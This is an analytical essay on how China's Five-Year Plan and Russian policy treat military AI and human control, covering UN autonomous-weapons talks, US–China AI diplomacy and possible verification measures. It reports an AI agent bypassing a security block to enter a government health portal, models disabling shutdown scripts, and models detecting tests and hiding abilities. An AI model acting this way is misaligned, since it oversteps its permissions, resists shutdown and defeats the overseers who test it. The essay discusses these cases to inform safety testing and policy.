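In papers for the United Nations, Chinese and Russian officials insist that people must control weapons with AI. But both governments define control so loosely that nearly all such weapons would remain unrestricted, and the military part of China's Five-Year Plan doesn't mention human control. Yet armies would seem to have more reason than civilian ministries to worry about losing control, because a weapon that ignores its operator can kill the soldiers who launched it.

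### "Intelligentised" warfare in the Five-Year Plan

Part Fifteen of the 15th Five-Year Plan covers the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. In EUCLERA's English version, it calls for development through "mechanization, informatization, and intelligentization". Mechanisation gave the PLA tanks and aircraft, and informatisation linked them through networks. With intelligentisation, AI helps to interpret sensor data and choose a response, and some machines act on their own. In a fight over an island, software might combine satellite, radar and drone data, identify the most important ships, suggest which unit should attack each one, and send unmanned boats ahead.

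The plan calls for the army to "fast-track" unmanned, intelligent combat forces, along with ways of countering an enemy's. It is vaguer about sensing and command, calling for better use of data and of the "network information system" to develop "an intelligent military system". In *China's new five-year plan reinforces PLA shift to 'intelligentised' warfare*, a feature for the defence publisher Janes, Nishanth P (2026) sees an emphasis on "unmanned and autonomous systems". "Autonomous" is an interpretation, since Part Fifteen doesn't use the word and a remote pilot can still steer an unmanned drone.

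No AI task in Part Fifteen has a date, a number or a budget. The title refers to the PLA's centenary, which falls in August 2027. The text also mentions a "Three-Step strategy", and Chinese leaders have dated its later steps to 2035 and mid-century. Neither reference specifies how many units should have intelligent weapons by the centenary, whereas the civilian AI+ policy has a target of 70% adoption for the same year.

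The plan also calls for a better channel for the army to adopt frontier technology from civilian developers, and for compatible military and civilian standards. An AI agent that a company built to schedule deliveries could end up scheduling ammunition deliveries, and its faults would carry over to military use.

Part Fifteen has no counterpart to the monitoring, early warning and emergency response that chapter 14 promises for AI. The control it insists on is political and concerns who commands the army. The Party has "absolute leadership" over the armed forces, and ultimate responsibility rests with the chairman of the Central Military Commission, Xi Jinping. A Party that keeps demanding more political loyalty from its soldiers is unlikely to welcome weapons that nobody controls, but Part Fifteen doesn't state that conclusion.

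### Russia's concept and the war in Ukraine

In 2022, Russia's armed forces adopted a concept for developing and using weapons with AI. Russia mentioned the concept in a 2025 submission to the UN, in a passage on how its forces follow the laws of war, but didn't describe its contents. According to *No New Rules Needed*, an article from the Lieber Institute, a law centre at the US Military Academy, the concept sets out internal guidelines on human accountability. Russia's National AI Strategy also emphasizes human accountability.

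Russia's state armament programme, a long-term procurement plan whose text is secret, sets out what the military will buy. Outsiders have to infer AI's place in it from speeches and from the weapons that reach the front. In January 2022, a month before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the US foreign policy institute FPRI (2022) described AI, robotics and greater autonomy in weapons and decision-making as priorities for modernising the Russian forces.

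The war has made these priorities more urgent. Both armies use huge numbers of drones and jam the radio links that operators use to steer them. A drone that needs a pilot is useless once it loses its link, but one that can recognise a tank and finish the attack alone may still hit its target. Jamming therefore gives both armies a reason to remove human control from the last seconds of an attack. It may also prevent an order to abort from reaching the drone.

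### How far to trust the public texts

Neither China nor Russia publishes figures on how often its AI weapons fail in tests or don't respond to an operator's command, and the law doesn't require them to. Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires states to check whether a new weapon would be lawful. In a June paper on military AI, the Russian Federation (2026) pointed out that the article neither explains how to conduct the check nor requires a state to share the results. Russia says it conducts these reviews, but outsiders can't tell whether one has ever led it to reject a weapon.

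China wrote its plan for the officials who must carry it out, so the plan's call for unmanned forces is good evidence of what the state intends. Diplomats write UN papers for other diplomats and can endorse human control in them with few consequences. These papers are more reliable evidence of what a government refuses to accept, because refusing draws criticism that the government would avoid unless it wanted to keep the option open.

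### The weapon China would ban

China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) proposes that states ban "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and regulate "acceptable" ones. It recommends banning weapons that have all five characteristics it lists.

One kind of loitering munition is a small drone that circles over a battlefield, looks for armoured vehicles with its camera, picks one and dives into it. In one possible design, the operator chooses the search area and can call off the attack by radio.

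| China's condition | What it requires | Does the drone meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Lethality | Enough explosive, or other means, to kill | Yes |
| Autonomy | No human intervention or control during the whole task | No, the operator can step in |
| Impossibility of termination | Nobody can stop it once it has started | No, while the radio works |
| Indiscriminate killing | It kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets | No, it looks for armoured vehicles |
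| Evolution | It learns by itself and expands its abilities beyond human expectations | No, its software is fixed |

The drone meets one of the five conditions. Without the radio, it would fly alone and nobody could recall it, so it would meet three. If engineers then added software that kept learning in unexpected ways, it would meet four, but the ban would still not cover it as long as it attacked tanks and not buses. Only a weapon that attacks anything at all would meet the fifth condition, and few armies would want one because it might attack their own troops.

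China's proposal also has no rule for the drone without a radio. The proposal describes acceptable weapons as ones that people can suspend "at any time", which nobody can do with this drone, but the drone does not meet its definition of unacceptable weapons either. The Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* concludes that any weapon that meets fewer than all five criteria may include autonomy, provided that people have an "appropriate" role. Lawfare, a US publication on law and national security, warned that such a narrow ban could be symbolic and implicitly legitimise other autonomous weapons.

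There is a case for starting with a narrow ban, since a short treaty that major armies obey may do more good than a broad one that they ignore. The protocol on blinding lasers, which China cites as its model, also bans a single kind of weapon. The 2022 paper asks for more specific criteria for autonomy and evolution, so the definition could still change.

Two of the five conditions, that nobody can stop the weapon and that it develops beyond human expectations, come close to defining loss of control. China has therefore proposed an international ban on weapons that escape their users' control, but the ban would cover only those that also kill indiscriminately.

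### Russia's case that existing law is enough

Russia objects even to sorting weapons in this way. In its 2025 submission, it warned against dividing weapons with AI into "bad" and "good" ones according to some states' political preferences, and said it saw no convincing reason for new bans. The laws of war already forbid attacks that fail to distinguish soldiers from civilians or that cause excessive civilian harm, and Russia considers them to cover a drone with AI just as they cover an artillery shell. On this view, the laws bind people, so the official who gives a machine its mission and orders its use is responsible for the result and must know how the machine works.

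The argument works for a weapon that behaves as its commander expects. If a drone attacks a bus for reasons that nobody can reconstruct, a court would struggle to decide whether the commander should have foreseen the attack. Records of how the software chose its target would help. But the Russian Federation's 2026 paper rejects "reliability, explainability and traceability" as subjective ideas that don't belong in the talks. The same paper lists reliability as an advantage of military AI and greater reliability as a way to keep it under control. Russia apparently accepts reliability as an aim for its engineers but not as a standard by which other states could judge its weapons.

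Russia's idea of human control is just as flexible. The 2025 submission calls for a way to intervene in a weapon's operation and deactivate it, which is more than press accounts report of the country's civilian AI law. But the intervention may come from a human operator "or the upper-level control system", which seems to allow one machine to supervise another. Each state may also choose its own forms of control, and Russia's list includes limits on targets, area and time. Such limits are useful, because a drone with a 20-minute battery can't stay out of control for long, but they also mean that a drone nobody can recall might still count as under human control.

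A loitering munition, a drone that destroys itself when it strikes, might not count as an autonomous weapon under a working definition that Russia's defence ministry used in 2018. The definition covers unmanned equipment "that is not a munition" (Russian Federation, 2018).

### Votes in New York, a veto in Geneva

Russia has opposed new rules more openly than China. In 2024, only Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against a UN General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, while China abstained, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots UN vote should spur treaty negotiations* (2024). The next resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), passed by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions. It urged states to complete the elements of an agreement with a view to future negotiations, according to *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*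 (2025), an account of the committee vote by the campaign group Stop Killer Robots. Assembly resolutions of this kind aren't binding, so opponents lose little when they are outvoted.

The negotiations would take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which includes a ban on blinding lasers. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so a single objection can block a decision. When they met in Geneva on 16 November 2026, Russia held up the conference in a dispute over observers' rights (Arete News, *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty*, 2026).

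A clear majority wanted to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 but gave way during the last night, according to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026). At around 2:00 a.m., the draft still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and by 3:30 neither was in the draft. The head of the Russian delegation had reportedly insisted that Moscow had given no instructions to agree to any negotiations.

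States agreed instead to "elaborate" an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and will decide afterwards whether it should be binding. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the United States also resisted a treaty and preferred voluntary norms. The Swiss government called the outcome a significant step forward, while the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate.

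These accounts barely mention China. A year earlier, China's *Working paper* (2025) had called the convention the most appropriate forum and expressed hope for substantive progress as soon as possible, while stressing consensus. As long as Russia and the United States object, China can support progress without showing how much it would accept.

### Who decides to use nuclear weapons

On 16 November 2024, at a meeting in Lima, Xi Jinping and President Joe Biden affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was the first such joint statement by China and the United States, and the two countries discussed military AI again at their summits in 2026. The Lima commitment is recorded in the official accounts of the meeting. It is not a treaty, and it includes no way for either side to verify the other's compliance.

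The commitment also covers only the decision itself, not the warning systems that inform it. If AI software analyses radar data and reports that 40 missiles are approaching, a president with ten minutes to respond still makes the decision, but bases it on the software's analysis. A commitment that also covered warning systems would protect against more errors but be much harder to verify.

Russia doesn't seem to have made a comparable commitment. Its published nuclear doctrine reserves the decision to use nuclear weapons for the president but doesn't specify what machines may do. Its UN papers on military AI from 2025 and 2026 don't mention nuclear weapons, although the principle that people are always responsible for decisions to use force would presumably cover them. One obstacle to such a commitment may be Perimeter, a Soviet-era system for passing on launch orders after an attack has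 killed the leadership. Accounts differ on how much of Perimeter is automatic, and a Russian pledge would invite questions about it.

### Do commanders want machines that obey?

Military planners may have their own reason to fear loss of control, because commanders want weapons that follow orders. Some official texts support this. In 2021 Russia committed to human control of autonomous weapons, however "advanced" they become. Its 2025 submission suggests that operators should monitor weapons continuously and be able to end a mission in an emergency. According to the Azure Forum's *Russian military debates AI development and use*, the Russian military's public statements emphasise AI as a tool that analyses data and leaves the final input to a person. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs wants AI to remain "secure, reliable, and controllable". By "controllable" it probably means under human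 control, since it also calls for a "people-centered approach" to military AI.

But the same governments give reasons for wanting autonomy that work against human control. China's 2022 paper describes the main purpose of autonomy as reducing dependence on people and outside resources, so that weapons adapt and survive better in battle. Russia calls speed, including in decision-making, the main advantage of AI, and every check by a person takes time.

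Russia's 2025 submission goes further, suggesting that AI weapons could reduce harm caused by an operator's errors, mental or physical state, and "moral, religious, ethical attitudes". Some attitudes, such as hatred of an enemy population, do lead to crimes, but moral attitudes also lead soldiers to refuse to fire on a crowd. A machine would not refuse, so a commander who wants obedience may have a reason to replace people with machines.

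Armies also accept weapons they can't control once fired or laid, such as artillery shells and landmines. For many purposes, commanders need much less control than safety researchers want. They need it only until launch, and can limit the damage by choosing the area and target beforehand.

As in Russia's civilian AI policy, when planners describe a weapon disobeying, the cause is often an enemy who jams or hacks it rather than the weapon's own software. The state news agency RIA Novosti reported that in November 2026 Putin also described AI as a potentially more powerful tool "in human hands", for creation or for harm, including military harm.

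Commanders probably have the most reason to fear losing control of AI in nuclear forces and high-level headquarters, where one mistake could start or lose a war. They have the least reason to fear it in cheap drones, which armies buy in large numbers and expect to lose. The war in Ukraine is pushing armies to make these drones more autonomous.

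## What the plans mean for international agreements on AI

China's Five-Year Plan calls for a new international organisation for AI, and Russia has agreed to join it. China's talks with the United States matter more for the risk of losing control of AI, because American and Chinese companies build nearly all of the most capable models. By early December 2026 the two governments had agreed in writing to discuss AI's risks and to set up a channel for incidents. Neither promise allows foreign inspections of laboratories or data centres, which an agreement on how companies build AI would probably require.

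### What the plans ask diplomats to seek

Internationally, the plan supports a World AI Cooperation Organization, an AI governance framework open to all countries, open-source technology, and help for the Global South (roughly, the developing countries of Asia, Africa and Latin America). Concordia AI sees no significant shift from earlier policy in these aims. The AI+ policy of August 2025 already backed the United Nations as the main channel for governing AI and called for countries to jointly assess the risks of AI applications.

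The plan sets no date or budget for these aims, but founding an organisation is a specific task, and China's foreign ministry had 29 signatures about four months after the plan was adopted. If the plan had included a line about preventing loss of control, the same diplomats would have had a basis for writing that aim into the organisation's founding agreement.

The plan also gives officials reasons to be wary of foreigners. In EUCLERA's English version, the opening chapter describes rivalry between major countries as "more intricate and intense than ever" and warns of hegemony and power politics. It calls on the country to secure "strategic initiative in fierce international competition". One of the plan's 18 parts is about self-reliance in technology.

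Russia's diplomats have a narrower task. The 2024 amendment to the National AI Strategy blames "unfriendly" countries for restricting Russia's access to AI, so the obvious partners are states that haven't joined the sanctions. In December 2024 President Putin announced an AI alliance with partners from BRICS, the group of large emerging economies that includes Russia and China. The presidential commission on AI discussed how to sell Russian systems abroad at its first session. According to RIA Novosti, its co-chair Maxim Oreshkin told reporters in July 2026 that Russia had the most modern AI technologies and was ready to offer them to other countries. These plans and statements do not call for Russian diplomats to seek limits on AI.

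### The organisation in Shanghai

Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement establishing it (Xinhua, *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization*, 2026). The signatories include Russia, Kazakhstan, Pakistan, Indonesia and Laos, and Asia Times (2026) describes China's new partners as mainly from the Global South. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the ceremony. His attendance gives the organisation some standing but doesn't make it part of the UN.

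Xinhua's longer Chinese report describes an independent intergovernmental organisation headquartered in Shanghai. The organisation is meant to promote cooperation and global governance, and to keep AI developing in a beneficial, fair and *anquan* (safe or secure) direction. The report mentions no inspectors, binding standards or penalties, and doesn't explain how members will vote or who will pay.

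Russia joined the organisation by government resolution, without ratification by parliament. Vesti reported on 18 November 2026 that Prime Minister Mikhail Mishustin had signed the resolution accepting the agreement. Russia's 1995 law on treaties requires parliament to ratify any agreement that transfers some of the state's powers to an international organisation or makes that organisation's decisions legally binding on Russia. The government's lawyers therefore probably concluded that this agreement did neither.

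Russia has therefore signed the agreement and completed its own approval. The resolution's remaining step is for the foreign ministry to notify the Chinese government. Xinhua already calls all 29 signatories founding members, but neither the Russian nor the Chinese reports give the number of acceptances the agreement needs to take effect. Xinhua says Oreshkin signed for Russia, while Rossiyskaya Gazeta's *Более 25 стран договорились о создании организации по сотрудничеству в сфере ИИ* (2026) names the digital development minister, Maksut Shadaev.

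### Where loss of control appears, and where it disappears

China has included the idea of human control in its own proposals since 2023, but the idea is much harder to find in texts that other countries have also approved.

| Text | Who approved it | What it offers on loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Global AI Governance Initiative, October 2023 | China | AI should always remain under human control |
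| China–Russia joint statement, May 2024 | China and Russia | Regular consultations on AI, but no shared commitment on this danger |
| BRICS leaders' declaration, July 2025 | BRICS members | "Potential risks", none singled out |
| Global AI Governance Action Plan, July 2025 | China | Risk testing, shared information on threats, emergency response |
| UN resolution on an AI panel and dialogue, August 2025 | UN General Assembly, by consensus | Scientific study of AI's risks in general |
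| World AI Cooperation Organization agreement, July 2026 | 29 countries | Safe or secure development, according to Xinhua |
| Xi's speech in Shanghai, July 2026 | China | Measures to forestall loss of control |

The other signatories may have different worries. A government with few data centres and no large AI company will care more about getting affordable models than about whether a laboratory in Hangzhou can switch one off. China wants these governments' support, so its diplomats have little reason to delay a joint text over a danger their partners didn't raise.

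The UN resolution created a panel of 40 scientists and a yearly dialogue between governments, both limited to civilian AI. The scientists serve in a personal capacity and publish an annual summary of the evidence without recommending policies. The dialogue is planned for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. China and Russia joined the consensus in 2025 and voted for the panel's members in February 2026, while the United States voted against them. The panel could report that current models resist shutdown, which would make the danger harder for governments to dismiss, but it has no power to examine a model that a company has not released.

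### Where Beijing and Moscow differ

In their 2024 joint statement, Russia welcomed China's AI governance initiative, and the two governments agreed to align their views on AI regulation in international bodies. Both object to American control of the technology that other countries depend on.

Their accounts of the new organisation nevertheless differ in emphasis. Xinhua puts governance and the direction of AI's development first. Sputnik, a Russian state news agency, lists wider access to AI technologies and services among the main aims, along with safe, ethical and trustworthy solutions. Rossiyskaya Gazeta emphasises preventing digital inequality. Access matters to a country that hopes to sell AI, and Russia and China are competing for the same users. For example, an Indonesian ministry choosing an AI assistant could pay for a Russian system or download a Chinese open-weight model for free.

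China and Russia also differ on the danger of losing control of AI. China's leader has called for measures against it when addressing foreign governments. Putin came closest to this in November 2026, when he said in a speech about Russian adoption of AI that agents try to get around bans. He proposed that Russia decide for itself which steps an agent may not take alone. A Russian diplomat could support an international text on human control without contradicting Putin, but would have no instruction to propose one.

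### What Washington and Beijing have written down

China and the United States began talks on AI before the current plan. After a summit in 2023, the two governments agreed to hold them, and officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. That November, the two countries issued the joint statement on human control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. In Beijing in May 2026, President Donald Trump and China's leader agreed to open a new intergovernmental dialogue on AI, as Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported. According to Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai, the meeting moved AI into a more pragmatic framework.

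Xi's visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September produced the most definite result. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives China's official list of outcomes, which includes an AI dialogue on "risks and benefits", with the next exchange in November, and "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". The White House published nearly the same commitments. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the two sides also agreed to sign a memorandum on preventing military crises, though the memorandum isn't specific to AI.

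The two texts already differ over what to call the technology. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House announced both sides would call AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. The Chinese list calls it AI throughout. The difference is probably harmless, but it shows that an American summary of what "both sides" agreed may not match what China is willing to publish.

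That caution applies even more to the Shenzhen summit of 19 November. According to Xinhua's Chinese account, Xi said the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination, prevent AI safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control, and Trump spoke of cooperation on "super intelligence". The account contains no agreement on military AI.

The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed "that humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how this would work.

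| Commitment | In a Chinese official text? | On the American side |
|---|---|---|
| AI dialogue, September | Yes | In a White House fact sheet |
| Incident channel, September | Yes | In the same fact sheet |
| The name "super intelligence" | No, the text uses "AI" | In the same fact sheet, as agreed by both |
| AI always under human control, November | Yes, as Xi's view of what the two countries should do | No matching written promise |
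| People involved in military decisions, November | No | Bessent's account in an interview |

Reports from Shenzhen, including BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), also described "minimum guardrails." China's account has no equivalent phrase, and without a list of the guardrails, there is no way to say whether either country has kept the promise. Neither government appears to have published results from the AI exchange due in November.

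### Four agreements they could try next

An international agreement is easier to reach when officials already have domestic instructions consistent with it. The table compares four possible agreements with Chinese and Russian planning texts.

| Agreement | Planning text that helps | Planning text that obstructs | What checking would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident hotline | China's early-warning and emergency-response system | Chinese secrecy rules; Russia's suspicion of foreign suppliers | Drills, timed messages, company logs |
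| Human control of nuclear decisions | The Party's command of the army; Russia's rule that the president decides | China's push for intelligent forces; Russia's emphasis on speed | Published procedures and talks between officers; software inspection is unlikely |
| Shared tests for loss of control | China's planned system for evaluating models; TC260's Framework 3.0; Russia's examination of models | Self-reliance in both; Putin's rule that Russians check models at every stage | A common method, access to models, proof of which model was tested |
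| Limits on training | China's caution about general AI and very large clusters | China's AI megaproject; Russia's drive for its own foundation models | Chip counts, power records, visits to data centres |

### A hotline for incidents

The incident channel is the only one of the four that China and the United States have both agreed to build. In *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？* (Chen, 2026), Chinese state television compared it to the Moscow–Washington hotline. The Soviet Union and the United States nearly went to war over missiles in Cuba in 1962, partly because messages took too long. They signed an agreement to set up the hotline in June 1963, and it was working by August. It was an encrypted telegraph, not a telephone.

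Chen's programme described the new AI channel as regular and institutionalised, but the official text contains only a promise to establish it. Kevin Rudd of the Asia Society said in the same programme that he understood the channel was already running.

The first difficulty is deciding when to use the incident channel. Stan (2026) points out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House fact sheet doesn't define an incident. Before the summit, American officials had proposed alerts for AI incidents that amount to national security threats. Those alerts would cover an agent breaking into a power grid, but perhaps not one that refuses to shut down inside its developer's laboratory. A warning about the second might be more useful, because engineers elsewhere could check their own models for the same fault before it caused damage.

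The second difficulty is that a government may not know what has happened. During the Cold War, each leader could find out whether his own side had launched a missile. In June 2026, according to Chen, an OpenAI agent collecting medical data bypassed a security block and entered an Australian government health portal. OpenAI noticed only in August and told Australia on 10 September. It could not have obeyed a rule requiring notice within a day of the intrusion. If the rule had instead required notice within a day of discovery, OpenAI would have been weeks late, but even if it had complied, Australia would have known nothing until August.

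A working channel therefore depends on domestic rules that make companies look for incidents and report them quickly. China's plan supports such rules by promising monitoring, early warning and emergency response. Russian officials could use Putin's call to protect critical infrastructure from AI incidents to support similar rules, but Russia has no equivalent channel with Washington.

Checking compliance would be fairly easy. The two governments could send surprise test messages and time the replies. After a real incident, they could compare the company's records with the time of the warning. Getting officials to send warnings would be harder, because a warning reveals a weakness. A Chinese official who reports an escaped agent also tells the US government which company has poor defences, and the American side has already alleged that Chinese models were involved in cyberattacks. Officials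 will use the channel more readily if their reports can't be used as evidence for new sanctions.

### People and nuclear weapons

China and the United States issued a statement in 2024 on human control over the use of nuclear weapons. They could extend it to Russia, broaden it to cover the warning systems that inform the decision to use these weapons, or describe how each side keeps a person in charge.

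The Chinese Party's insistence on absolute command of the army and Russia's rule that the president decides both conflict with automatic launch, which makes it easier to agree on limiting it. The obstacle is the speed of an attack, because planners who fear that an enemy's first strike could destroy their leaders within minutes may want a machine that can retaliate without their orders.

Bessent's account suggests how much the wording matters. In one sentence he spoke of people in "any military decisions", and in another he said that no "major military operation" should start without a human involved. Under the second version, a general could approve an operation with a thousand drones and leave every later choice of target to software. The approval would count even if the general had no time to question the machine's advice.

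In a case that Chen's programme took from CNN, an American intelligence analyst's chatbot misidentified a merchant ship's cargo, and forces prepared to board the ship in the belief that it carried nuclear material. An officer re-examined the intelligence report, found that AI had helped produce it, and discovered the error. The check was useful because the officer could examine the basis for the conclusion. A nuclear agreement could require a similar check by having commanders confirm a machine's warning with a source that doesn't use the same software.

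No government will let a rival examine its nuclear command software, and even an honest inspection would prove little, because technicians could change the software the next day. Governments would have to check compliance through published procedures, talks between officers and spying. These checks are weak, but a state would gain little by cheating, because its leaders have reason to avoid a war started by faulty software whether or not their rival takes the same precaution.

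### Testing models together

Of the possible forms of agreement, shared tests would address loss of control most directly. TC260's Framework 3.0 describes models that disable a shutdown script, and American researchers study the same behaviour. Specialists on both sides could therefore agree on a test for it without first agreeing on what *anquan* means.

Suppose two laboratories, one on each side, give the same publicly available model a long task on an isolated computer, order it to stop halfway through, and record whether it stops. Each runs the test 1,000 times. If one finds 3 failures and the other 40, they know their methods differ and can look for the reason. Once their results agree, each can apply the test to its own models.

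If a model obeys stop orders in all 1,000 test runs, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that it fails less than about 3 times in 1,000, so an agent that receives a million stop orders could still ignore up to about 3,000 of them. The calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way outside the laboratory, and Framework 3.0 warns that some models recognise a test and hide what they can do.

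A company could pass an inspection by submitting a compliant model and then selling a different one. Engineers can compute a short code, called a hash, from a model's files, and the hash changes if anyone alters a single number in them. An inspector could compare the hash of the tested model with that of the model running on the company's servers, without copying either model.

Openness currently makes Chinese models easier to check than American ones. Outsiders can test an open-weight model without asking permission, as the British government did with Moonshot's Kimi K3. The best American models are mostly closed, so Chinese testers can query them only through their makers' services. This difference may not last, because some Chinese developers have begun to hold back their most capable models for safety reasons, which removes those models from independent foreign testing. A shared testing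 agreement would then become more valuable but also harder to reach.

A country can design and train its AI models alone and still use the same tests as other countries, as it does with crash tests for cars. Self-reliance is therefore less of an obstacle to international agreements than it may seem. Putin's demand that Russians control their models at every stage, including the final check, would rule out foreign examiners, but it wouldn't prevent a Russian laboratory from adding a stop test to the examination that the new AI law requires and publishing the method and score.

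### Limits on training

A limit on training would bar companies from building models above a certain size or ability until they could show that people would stay in control. It is the most ambitious of the four and the one the planning texts support least. China's caution about general AI and very large clusters leaves room for such a limit, and Framework 3.0 calls for research into agreed rules for catastrophic risks. But the same framework puts promoting innovation first, and the plan funds chips, computing and an AI megaproject. Russian planners have even less reason to agree, since a limit at today's level could keep Russia behind the leaders.

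Negotiators would have to choose something to measure. One candidate is the total number of calculations in a training run:

total = number of chips × useful calculations per second × seconds

A chip that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations per second would do about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ a day. Reaching a limit of 10²⁶ calculations would take about 2.9 million chip-days, or 29,000 chips running for 100 days. If each chip and its cooling use 1.4 kilowatts, the site would draw about 40 megawatts. Inspectors could find a data centre of that size from its power supply and ask for its records.

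A company could also spread the work over ten sites with 2,900 chips each. Training across distant sites is slower and harder, but each site would draw only 4 megawatts, as many ordinary data centres do. Checking would then require counting all the advanced chips in a country, as well as the big buildings. A fixed limit would also weaken over time, because engineers keep finding ways to get the same ability from fewer calculations.

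The drive for self-reliance obstructs this agreement. When a Chinese company buys an American chip under licence, the seller and the US government know that the chip exists, but a chip that China designs and makes itself appears in no foreign record. The closer China gets to independence in hardware, the more an agreement would depend on Chinese declarations and on inspectors whom Beijing agreed to admit. Russia buys many of its chips despite sanctions, so an honest count would also expose its suppliers.

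### A mandate to negotiate, or a reason to refuse inspectors?

Safety language in a plan can help diplomats even without funding. A Chinese official who proposes talks on monitoring or emergency response can quote chapter 14 of the plan instead of arguing that the subject belongs on the agenda. Xi has made this easier still. In Shanghai in July and again in Shenzhen in November, he called for human control of AI, and The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) reported the same message from the White House in September. Chinese officials look to the leader's words for direction, so three statements in five months give them considerable room to negotiate.

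The September agreement fits this argument. China accepted an incident channel six months after adopting a plan that calls for early warning and emergency response, so its negotiators could agree to the channel without departing from any domestic text. The plan may not have caused the agreement, since American officials also pressed for the channel.

Sceptics, however, can point to several reasons why inspection would be unwelcome. Both states treat chips, data and models as matters of national strength. Both keep military planning secret, and China requires experts who advise on its plans to protect state secrets. Officials have strong career reasons to meet targets for computing and adoption, and none of the plans rewards them for opening a data centre to foreign inspectors.

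This argument is right about the present but too strong as a prediction. The Soviet Union resisted inspections for decades, then accepted them in the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, international inspectors visit chemical plants in both China and Russia, although those plants also hold commercial secrets. Secretive governments have admitted inspectors when they wanted something in return and could limit what the inspectors saw.

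Limited access is harder to arrange for AI than for chemical plants in one respect, because someone could copy a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, onto a small drive. A host government would therefore want to run any test on its own machines and allow foreign specialists only to watch the results. The hash comparison would suit such a visit. Counting chips would be more intrusive, because a rival could learn from a complete count how much computing power a country has for every purpose, including war.

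The mandate is also narrower than Xi's repetition of it suggests. The phrase "human control" does not commit China to any test, threshold or date, and loss of control is not among the dangers named in the plan. A cautious negotiator could spend years exchanging views on deepfakes and still be following instructions. The argument hardly applies to Russia yet, because its diplomats have no instruction in any planning text to discuss loss of control.

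### How American policy changes the odds

American officials have set their own limits on what the talks can produce. According to Stan, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, wrote in September that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The United States has also asked the G20, the group of large economies, not to govern AI. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that in Shenzhen Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for human control.

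The American refusal of binding cooperation makes it harder for Chinese safety officials to argue at home for limits on training, because colleagues can reply that Washington would refuse the same limits. It also lets Beijing praise binding cooperation with little risk that the United States will accept the offer and ask to see China's data centres. The Shanghai organisation, in turn, faces little competition for the support of countries that want an international body of some kind, though it may have no power over anyone.

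Restrictions on chips also push China towards self-sufficiency. On 16 November, three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced AI chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad. Bessent said that Nvidia's H200 remained the most advanced chip China could buy under licence, and that orders were few because China was building its own. Chinese commentators quoted by Asia Times before the September summit had predicted that more curbs would have this effect on companies.

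The restrictions slow Chinese training while they work, which some people who fear losing control of AI may welcome. But they also remove a means of checking a later agreement. A company that rents chips in Malaysia leaves records with the data centre's owner, which it wouldn't do if it trained on Chinese chips in Guizhou. Washington could in principle offer access to chips in return for inspections or shared tests, but nothing reported from the 2026 summits suggests that either side has proposed this.

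Bessent insisted that competition wouldn't affect the understanding on military AI. That is plausible, because neither country would lose its lead in technology by keeping a person in charge of an attack or setting up a hotline. Shared tests could threaten a country's lead by showing that its best model is unsafe to sell, and limits on training would weaken it.

Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December 2026, at the G20 summit in Miami. According to Xinhua, they also agreed in Shenzhen to draw up an action plan for relations between their countries. If the understanding on military decisions is as firm as Bessent described, the two governments should find it easy to state it in that plan, in both Chinese and English.
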